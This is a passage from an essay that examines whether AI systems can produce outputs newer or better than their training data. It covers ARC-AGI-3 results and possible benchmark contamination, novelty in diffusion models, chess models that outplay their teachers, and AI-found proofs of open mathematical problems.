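Better memory can't be the whole explanation, because scores also rose steeply on the common harness. The models may have become better at handling unfamiliar tasks, or developers may have trained them on tasks that made ARC-AGI-3 more familiar.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says developers could do this by having a model write and solve new tasks of the same type, checking the solutions automatically, training the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeating this for millions of tasks. A private test task may then be very close to one the model has practised on, even if no test task leaked. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours ARC-AGI uses for them, although the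 prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. This strongly suggests that Gemini 3's training set included ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

Claude Opus 5 could have benefited in the same way. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public, and that Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gain on the benchmark. Guanghan Ning compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games he had built and described in *Witness* (2026). Opus 5 did better overall, but its improvement was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on a particular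 genre of puzzle.

Greg Kamradt, a co-creator of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Kamradt is right that a single game can't settle the matter, but the smaller overall gain on *Witness* is harder to dismiss. Ning stands by that finding, while agreeing that the improvement was broad.

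*DiG-bench* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the models tested in March lacked the necessary reasoning. It describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the private games in March, completed every level of all five. The grids may therefore have caused part of the original difficulty, though the public games are easier and the text versions lost some of the spatial logic. This explanation also conflicts with the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which argues that models could read the grids well. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers gave it a hand-crafted harness. But it still scored zero in another game with the same harness, so what limited the models may have differed from game to game.

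Newer models have also done well on games that were unpublished before the test. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played from newly written games and all 100 it played from the public games. However, agents running on Opus 5.5 wrote the new games, several of which are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has played them. The new games could be easy for Opus 5.5 for reasons unrelated to learning.

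This evidence is not enough to determine how much of the rise came from practice and how much from better general reasoning. But practice on similar puzzles can teach a model only habits, such as pressing each key once and watching what moves, so the model still has to discover the rules of a private game by playing it. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also benefits from such habits. The designers built the rules from a few basic ideas, such as symmetry, gravity and objects that collide, so many of the games are probably new combinations of familiar parts. If Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar token sequences covers this degree of novelty, the results count against it.

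ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, noting that the games in its test are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Ning expects progress on ARC-AGI-3 to resemble progress on programming tests, where developers first trained models for the most prominent tests and models later handled a wider range of problems. If so, the limit would not be inherent to AI systems, though developers would have to work deliberately each time they extended that range.

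The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this as a basic difference from people, whose ability to reason it says is "not bound by domain knowledge". Experiments on people don't support such a sharp contrast. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". 29 out of 40 chose correctly when the rule was about drinking beer and being over 19, but none of them did when it was about letters and numbers.

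## Whether outputs can be newer or better than the training examples

If step 5 of the argument is right, an image generator can't go beyond its training images even when the request is as familiar as "draw a face". Researchers can test this by comparing a system's outputs with its training data to see whether the outputs are new and whether they are better.

### New to whom

An output can be new compared with the training set, with what the system's makers knew, or with everything anyone has produced before. Lovelace's objection was about what the makers knew. Margaret Boden distinguished *psychological* creativity, having an idea new to oneself, from *historical* creativity, having an idea nobody has had before. A pupil who works out for herself that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2 is creative only in the first sense.

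Franceschelli and Musolesi count a text that isn't in a model's training set as new in the psychological sense. It may also be new in the historical sense, since developers train on most of the text they can get. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish both from novelty "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who has never read a limerick may find a model's limerick original because the form is new to them.

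Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a sonnet about prime numbers.
- *Exploring* finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening.
- *Transforming* changes the style or the rules, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he wrote music without a home key.

FunSearch's set of 512 points was a case of exploring, since the rules of the cap set problem stayed the same.

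### How researchers measure novelty

The simplest measure of a text's novelty is the share of its word sequences that don't occur in the training data. "The lighthouse keeper audited eleven walruses" contains two sequences of five words, and both are probably new. In 2021 Thomas McCoy and colleagues used such measures on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Short word sequences in its output were new less often than in human writing, but whole sentence structures were new at least as often. GPT-2 also sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. In 2024 Ximing Lu and colleagues measured how much of a text one could piece together from snippets already on the web. By their index, the work of professional writers was on average 66 per cent more original than text from language models.

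These measures don't distinguish new ideas from new wording. A famous proof rewritten in fresh words gets a high score, and so does a string of random letters.

To check whether a generated image is new, researchers usually compare it with the most similar training image. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and counts a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image is above 0.6, where 1 is the maximum. A picture that copies only the background of a training image may score below 0.6 and count as new. Marion and Wu also distinguish novelty from *fidelity*, which is how well the generated images match the kind of images the model should produce. A useful generator needs both, because pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and an exact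 copy has high fidelity but no novelty.

Human judges can assess value as well as novelty. The survey *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports that non-experts often disagree with one another, and that even when they agree, their ratings don't match experts' ratings. But experts can only recognise copies of work they know, and they can overrate an idea that nobody has tried.

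Both problems have affected studies of research ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had specialists in language technology rate ideas without telling them whether each came from a person or a language model. The model's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ones 4.8. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, spending more than 100 hours on each idea. Once reviewers could see the results, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Also in 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24 per cent paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. These models are now a couple of years old, and newer ones may do better, but a high novelty rating from a reviewer who hasn't searched for earlier work is still weak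 evidence that an idea is new.

### Why an image generator doesn't just copy

Novelty is easier to explain for image generators than for text generators, because researchers have a theory that predicts individual outputs of image generators. Many of these are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to images, and a network learns to predict each original from its noisy version. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the network's prediction at each step.

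Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle: a network that achieved its training objective perfectly would only reproduce training images. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of the training images:

prediction = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy image, xᵢ is the i-th training image, |y − xᵢ| is the distance between them, and σ is the strength of the noise. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

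Suppose the training set consists of two images of one pixel each, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.6. If σ is 1, the white image has a weight of 0.52, so the prediction is a medium grey. If σ is 0.1, the white image has a weight above 0.999, so the prediction is almost pure white. As the noise decreases, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. The picture moves towards that image, which increases its weight further, until the picture matches it. Any originality in a diffusion model must therefore come from its failure to fit the training objective perfectly.

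Kamb and Ganguli attribute this failure to two features of convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of parameters across an image. One is *locality*, which means that the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The other is *translation symmetry*, which means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is, so shifting the input shifts the output. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible predictions under each restriction and worked out which images those predictions produce.

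| Restriction on the network | Images it generates |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Translation symmetry | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. With patches of three by three pixels, every generated pixel is black or white, and its colour must match most of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. An image with 32 rows has 16 pairs of rows, and colouring each pair black or white gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, permitted images. All but two of these are new, and other striped images also meet the condition.

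### How well the theory predicts real images

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with trained networks on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, faces, and a mix of animals and vehicles. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and measured how closely the resulting images matched using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the collection and the network. The formulas require no training, but Kamb and Ganguli had to use the trained networks to determine the patch size at each stage.

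The formulas even reproduce the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Two distant parts of the image can then each develop into a leg, because neither depends on the other.

The theory is less accurate for networks with *attention* layers, which let each part of an image depend on distant parts. For one such network, the median r² was 0.77, still much better than the 0.48 obtained by assuming that the network copies training images. But the network often produced a recognisable object where the formula produced an incoherent patchwork. So the theory explains where new combinations come from in simple networks, but not what turns them into a sensible picture in more capable ones.

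Researchers also disagree about why networks rely on small patches. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to strong correlations between some pixel values in the images themselves. They found that the best possible linear predictor relies on similar patches, although nobody designed it to.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, changing the number of *pooling* layers, which shrink the image so that later layers take in a larger area at once. The network mostly copied training photographs with four pooling layers, produced new and fairly realistic faces with three, and produced distorted ones with two. Since the data were identical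 each time, their statistics can't be the whole explanation. Locality can't be the whole explanation either, because reducing the number of *channels*, the separate values a layer computes at each point, made the faces blurry without changing the patch size. Levine and Weiss conclude that a network produces good new images only if its inductive bias suits the data.

Whether a network copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. According to Marion and Wu, networks in normal use are large enough to memorise their training images, but developers stop training them long before they do. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) and a separate study by Favero and colleagues found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images. If a network starts to copy 2,000 images after 50,000 steps, it would start to copy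 2 million after about 50 million steps. In Marion and Wu's experiments, larger networks began copying sooner, but the best images they produced before that point were better than those from smaller networks.

Copying still happens, especially when an image appears in the training data many times. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using captions from the most duplicated pictures in its training set. They found about 100 near-copies of training images.

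### A chess model that plays better than its teachers

A generator trained on bad drawings could produce new drawings that are just as bad. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained by imitation can do better than any of its examples. They trained transformers on chess games from Lichess, each only on games by players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and the researchers did not give them the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

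| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | Not above 1500 |

A 450-point lead means an expected score of about 93 per cent, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from.

It played this well only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses its moves. At temperature τ, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two moves have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and a temperature near zero makes the program choose the more probable move almost every time.

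Suppose the training data come from three players who each make one mistake in three positions:

| Position | Ana's move | Ben's move | Cleo's move | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

A model that imitates the players perfectly gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in each position. At a temperature of 1, it plays two of the three positions correctly on average, the same as each player. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever all the players face the same positions, the model's expected result at this temperature is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common move and gets all three positions right.

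This works only if the players make different mistakes. If all three had made the same wrong move in position 1, the model would have made it too, and would still have got only two positions right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model didn't improve on its players. In common positions, the moves in its training data varied less than those in the data from weaker players. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of only three datasets.

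Lowering the temperature helped more in some positions than in others. For the first model, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

### Answers that none of the sources had

Other experiments use invented facts, so that researchers can control exactly what each source knows. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, had 100 simulated experts write about a fictional world. Each expert was right about 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After further training on what they wrote, GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. If the errors are spread evenly over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer has a share of just 1.6 per cent, so the right answer is still the most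 common at 20 per cent.

People often share the same misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still outperform its sources if experts write mostly about subjects they know. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect even when each expert was right about only 1 per cent of the facts.

In both of these experiments, at least some sources had the right answer. The third experiment tested questions that no single source could answer. For example, one expert might know that Mira was born in Tolven, and another that the river through Tolven is the Ask, but neither could name the river in Mira's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34 per cent of such questions correctly, while simple guessing strategies got 20 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate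 step, it got more than 60 per cent right.

These answers can be deduced from the data, but no source had combined the two facts, and the model often failed to combine them too.

### The objection that this is only remixing and removing errors

A defender of step 5 can accept all these results and still argue that they contain nothing really new. The images are mosaics of training patches, and most of the chess players in the example had already found the right moves.

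"Mosaic" accurately describes the output of simple image generators. But the patches used at the end of the process are so small that rearranging them can produce almost any image. The patches used in the early stages are much larger, so the overall layout depends more on the training images.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found that when a model has enough training data, one can often leave out any single image, or all the work of any single creator, without affecting a given output. Such outputs also differ in this way from a collage, which is made from a few identifiable pictures and would have a hole if one were removed. Outputs still depend on the data as a whole, since a model trained without any faces would presumably be unable to draw one.

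The objection is partly right about the chess models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model that chooses the most common move can't correct a mistake that most players make, or find a move that none of them would consider. To do either, a system needs another source of correction, such as self-play.

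But this limit applies only to learning by imitation alone, and it is higher than the argument implies. A chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at 1450. Error removal explains the improvement, but the model still played better than the players it learned from. People improve in similar ways, for example when a student learns from several teachers and avoids the mistakes peculiar to each.

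### Whether creativity depends on the producer

Some philosophers hold that even a new and valuable output isn't creative unless it came about in the right way. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe two examples from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Movements of the Earth's crust produce diamonds, some of them original in form, but nobody calls the crust creative. A person who accidentally spills paint onto a canvas and forms a beautiful picture hasn't been creative either. Gaut concludes that creativity requires "flair", which includes purpose, understanding and judgement.

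By this standard, Franceschelli and Musolesi find language models lacking. They think some of the gaps are easy to close in principle, such as the lack of a loop in which a model evaluates and revises its own work. Models that reason at length before answering now have something like this loop. Franceschelli and Musolesi think the hard part is intention and awareness of one's own creative process, and no measurement of outputs could show that a model has these.

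Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, proposes a standard that is based on process and doesn't require consciousness. A creative machine must identify what is wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences, and use them to revise both its knowledge and its view of the problem. A program that only answers prompts doesn't do this, while one that plans and runs its own experiments might do much of it. Zeng also includes ethical requirements, which make the standard harder to accept as an account of creativity because, as Ismayilzada and colleagues point out, people can be creative in designing instruments of torture.

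These accounts don't support step 5, even if they are right about what deserves the word "creative". Gaut's examples work only because the diamond and the painting are original. If they weren't, Gaut wouldn't need to mention purpose or understanding to explain why the crust and the clumsy visitor don't count as creative. His account therefore assumes that something without creativity can produce something new.

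## Mathematical and scientific results that were in no training set

A correct solution to an open problem is better evidence against step 5 than a new picture of a face. If nobody had solved the problem by the time a model's training data ended, the data can't have contained the solution. In mathematics, a computer can often check that the solution is right as well. Four questions help to judge how much a claimed discovery shows:

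1. Was the answer already in the literature?
2. What did people supply?
3. Was there a verifier?
4. In which of the five senses was the result derivable from the training data?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found existing solutions in published papers that the main online list of these problems did not include.

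### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

That list belongs to the mathematician Thomas Bloom. It has 1,217 problems, just over half of them unsolved, and many are obscure. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test using 68 problems from the list, all open in August 2026, that Bloom considered both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

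The verifier was Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel can't check whether the statement being proved matches the intended problem, so mathematicians have to check that. Here the organisers fixed the statements beforehand, and another program rejected proofs of anything else.

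OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The cost across all attempts came to over $220,000, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the five solutions:

| Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
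|---|---|---|---|
| If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Can a network need infinitely many colours to keep linked points different, however close every finite part is to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Must the number of different primes that divide sums of pairs from n whole numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
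| Does a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contain every tree with k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern for which about n^α is the most links a network of n points can have without containing it? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first problem, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8, which has 16 subset sums, counting zero for the empty set. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra got it down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the largest can fall below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ.

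Erdős and his co-authors had also expected the opposite answer to the second problem. A model that only repeated the opinions in its training data would therefore have got both problems wrong. On a first look, Astra's six solutions to the second problem seem to use three different arguments, which would be odd if the model were reciting one it had memorised.

### A proof by counting friends

The fourth result in the table, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is the easiest to explain because Astra's proof is short. The conjecture is about networks of points and links, which can be pictured as people and friendships. A tree is a connected pattern without closed loops, such as a chain of four people or one person with three friends. The conjecture is that if the people in a group have more than k − 2 friends within it on average, the group contains every tree of k people.

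The condition can't be weaker. If the group consists of separate circles of k − 1 people who are all friends with one another, everyone has exactly k − 2 friends, but no circle is large enough to contain a tree of k people.

Astra's proof uses every possible ordering of the people in a line. A friend of the first person in line is "wasted" if the people from the front up to and including that friend don't yet contain the tree with the first person in a chosen position. If the tree is one person with k − 1 friends, and the chosen position is the middle, then the first k − 2 friends in line are wasted and the next one completes the tree. For other trees, the number of wasted friends varies from line to line, but the proof shows by induction that it averages at most k − 2.

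Everyone is at the front equally often, so the first person has more than k − 2 friends on average. So in at least one line, some friend isn't wasted, which means the group contains the tree.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are both textbook methods. Mathematicians knew both throughout the 64 years the conjecture was open, and had used various methods to prove many special cases.

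Of the five senses of "derived", "deducible from" fits best, since the axioms of mathematics are in any large training set. The proof also recombines known techniques. The special cases gave the conjecture some statistical support, but they didn't contain the argument. Nobody had found the proof until 2026, when a model found it in one of three attempts, for $363.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announces a proof that they do if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Clay's statement of the problem allows such a force.

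A proof of this kind can start by choosing a motion and calculating what force the equations would require to produce it. The hard part is finding a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced infinite speeds in related equations by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. But when they combined the layers, the force was no longer smooth enough. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up. Individual terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

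Much of the method was already in the literature, although the answer was not. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians had expected this to be the next Clay problem solved.

OpenAI's staff guided the agents as well as posing the question. They began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's problems. They asked some groups of AI agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later they used another AI tool to combine the groups' best ideas. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents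 started. By OpenAI's account, the later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the missing step came from the agents.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in an OpenAI programming tool. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders can't check this. But the pair hadn't yet solved the prize problem, so their drafts couldn't have given OpenAI's model a finished proof.

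Another OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed it was technically correct. On 11 September Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its own review will take much longer. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the written proof hasn't been checked by computer.

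Nobody has yet confirmed an answer to the version without an outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a claimed solution in which the speed also becomes infinite, but they haven't released a data file that others need to check a key step.

### Proofs that nobody has read in full

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. The positions of these points determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a simple estimate.

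Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. These checks are more thorough than those most published proofs get, but they don't explain why the hypothesis is true. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

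Credit for this result is the hardest to divide between person and machine. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert in those parts. The work also had precedents. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had used decades of earlier research to raise the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 per cent. Mathematicians have only begun to study the full proof, so it is still unclear how much of it rests on known techniques.

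A proof that OpenAI announced in October owes a clearer debt to earlier work. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Clay's problem is to show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the first part. In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean proof corresponds to this part of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The 1,147-page written proof remains unpublished, and the committee doesn't claim to fully understand it.

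The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the second part and guesses a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved the second part soon, that would be evidence that AI systems don't need so much groundwork from people.

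### Known techniques and selected successes

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still say that the systems only searched among known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom give this some support by noting that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged old one.

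Solutions to open problems generally combine existing ideas, including the solutions people find. If such combinations don't count as new, much of published mathematics isn't new either. The models must also have picked out promising steps, because a blind search through all possible proofs would have taken far too long. They learned to do that from their training data, but the data didn't contain the proofs they found.

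Selective reporting is a more serious problem for judging how capable the models are. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and computer science and said the solutions cost roughly $2,000 each to find. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about AI results in general, adding that companies often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped.

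The 68-problem test avoids this because Bloom chose the problems in advance and Epoch AI reported the failures. Astra's 3 per cent success rate implies a cost of about $10,000 per solution. The rate may understate its mathematical ability, because models also had to write their proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

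In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through this release. OpenAI couldn't have picked that list to suit its model, so the successes are hard to attribute to a favourable choice of problems, but nobody outside the company knows what they cost.

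Evidence also comes from outside the companies' announcements. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August, up from 4 per cent in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6 per cent. These are the mathematicians' own judgements of how much it helped.

Selective reporting can exaggerate how often AI systems succeed, but a false proof would still fail Lean's checks. One counterexample refutes step 5, however many failures went unreported.

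### An enzyme system

Claims in empirical science are harder to judge, because no proof checker can confirm that an enzyme behaves as predicted. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already shared its own findings about the system with the model. If so, Claude's contribution is whatever it added to those findings, and measuring it would require comparing what the group gave the model with what the model returned.

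Training data on similar enzymes can statistically support a model's hypothesis about an enzyme but usually don't entail it. Findings that researchers add to the prompt are new evidence from outside the training data. Researchers still have to test the hypothesis by experiment, which can be slow and can give an ambiguous result. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, by contrast, needed no further evidence once Lean had accepted it.

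## Whether a model can form a new concept or axiom

Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture didn't need a new axiom or concept. A sceptic can accept that AI systems have solved all of these problems and still hold that they can't supply the premises of a new theory. Supplying such premises is close to what Boden called transformational creativity. This is probably the strongest current version of the argument that AI systems are limited, because it leaves out the claims that experiments have refuted. Its main example is Einstein's 1915 general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

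### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

The fullest version comes from Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans:

| Inference | What one knows | What one concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
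| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. *Abduction* is proposing a new hypothesis that would explain an observation, and Zahavy includes hypotheses that introduce a new rule. His argument has four premises:

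1. Induction needs data that the existing theory gets wrong. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no error, so a system that learns by reducing error would have had almost nothing to learn from.
2. Deduction works out the consequences of axioms, so it can't supply the axioms.
3. The theory therefore needed abduction. Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. This is the *equivalence principle*.
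4. Language models can't do this, because they handle words about falling without any experience of it.

Zahavy grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. Newer evidence supports him. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each would take a leading expert most of a day, but they called only for known methods. The physicists who set the problems marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were their own.

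The scope of Zahavy's claim is less clear. He writes in his abstract that language models lack the mechanism for abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, and says they lack only "manipulative" abduction, which means inventing an explanation that nobody has put into words. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because Zahavy himself describes ARC-AGI puzzles as requiring an abductive leap, and the best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first version.

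### Learned maps and forward-looking theories

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. He, Naman Agarwal and Siddhartha Dalal trained small transformers on puzzles whose ideal answers they could calculate. In one, a secret code pairs every symbol with a different symbol, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. If there are 20 symbols and the network has seen 12 pairs, 8 possibilities remain for the next one, so the ideal prediction gives each a probability of 1/8. The networks came very close to the ideal probabilities. Misra thinks language models reason well within a map they have learned from data. According to gentic.news, he holds that real discovery requires a new map, which current architectures can't make.

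*Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (Misra, 2026) argues that deep learning learns a program's outputs but not the program itself. It uses the digits of π as an example. The digits look random, so their statistics don't help predict the next one, but a very short program can generate them all.

Suppose a program generates digits that look random. A learner that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 3.32 bits per digit, while one that runs the program has a loss of zero, so the training objective favours the program. But the program is hard to find by gradient descent, because a version that is almost right may predict no better than chance, which leaves no gradual reduction in loss to guide the search. Networks can get further when the data give more guidance. For example, a network trained on orbits came to represent the force of gravity once researchers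 limited how much of the orbit's history it could use.

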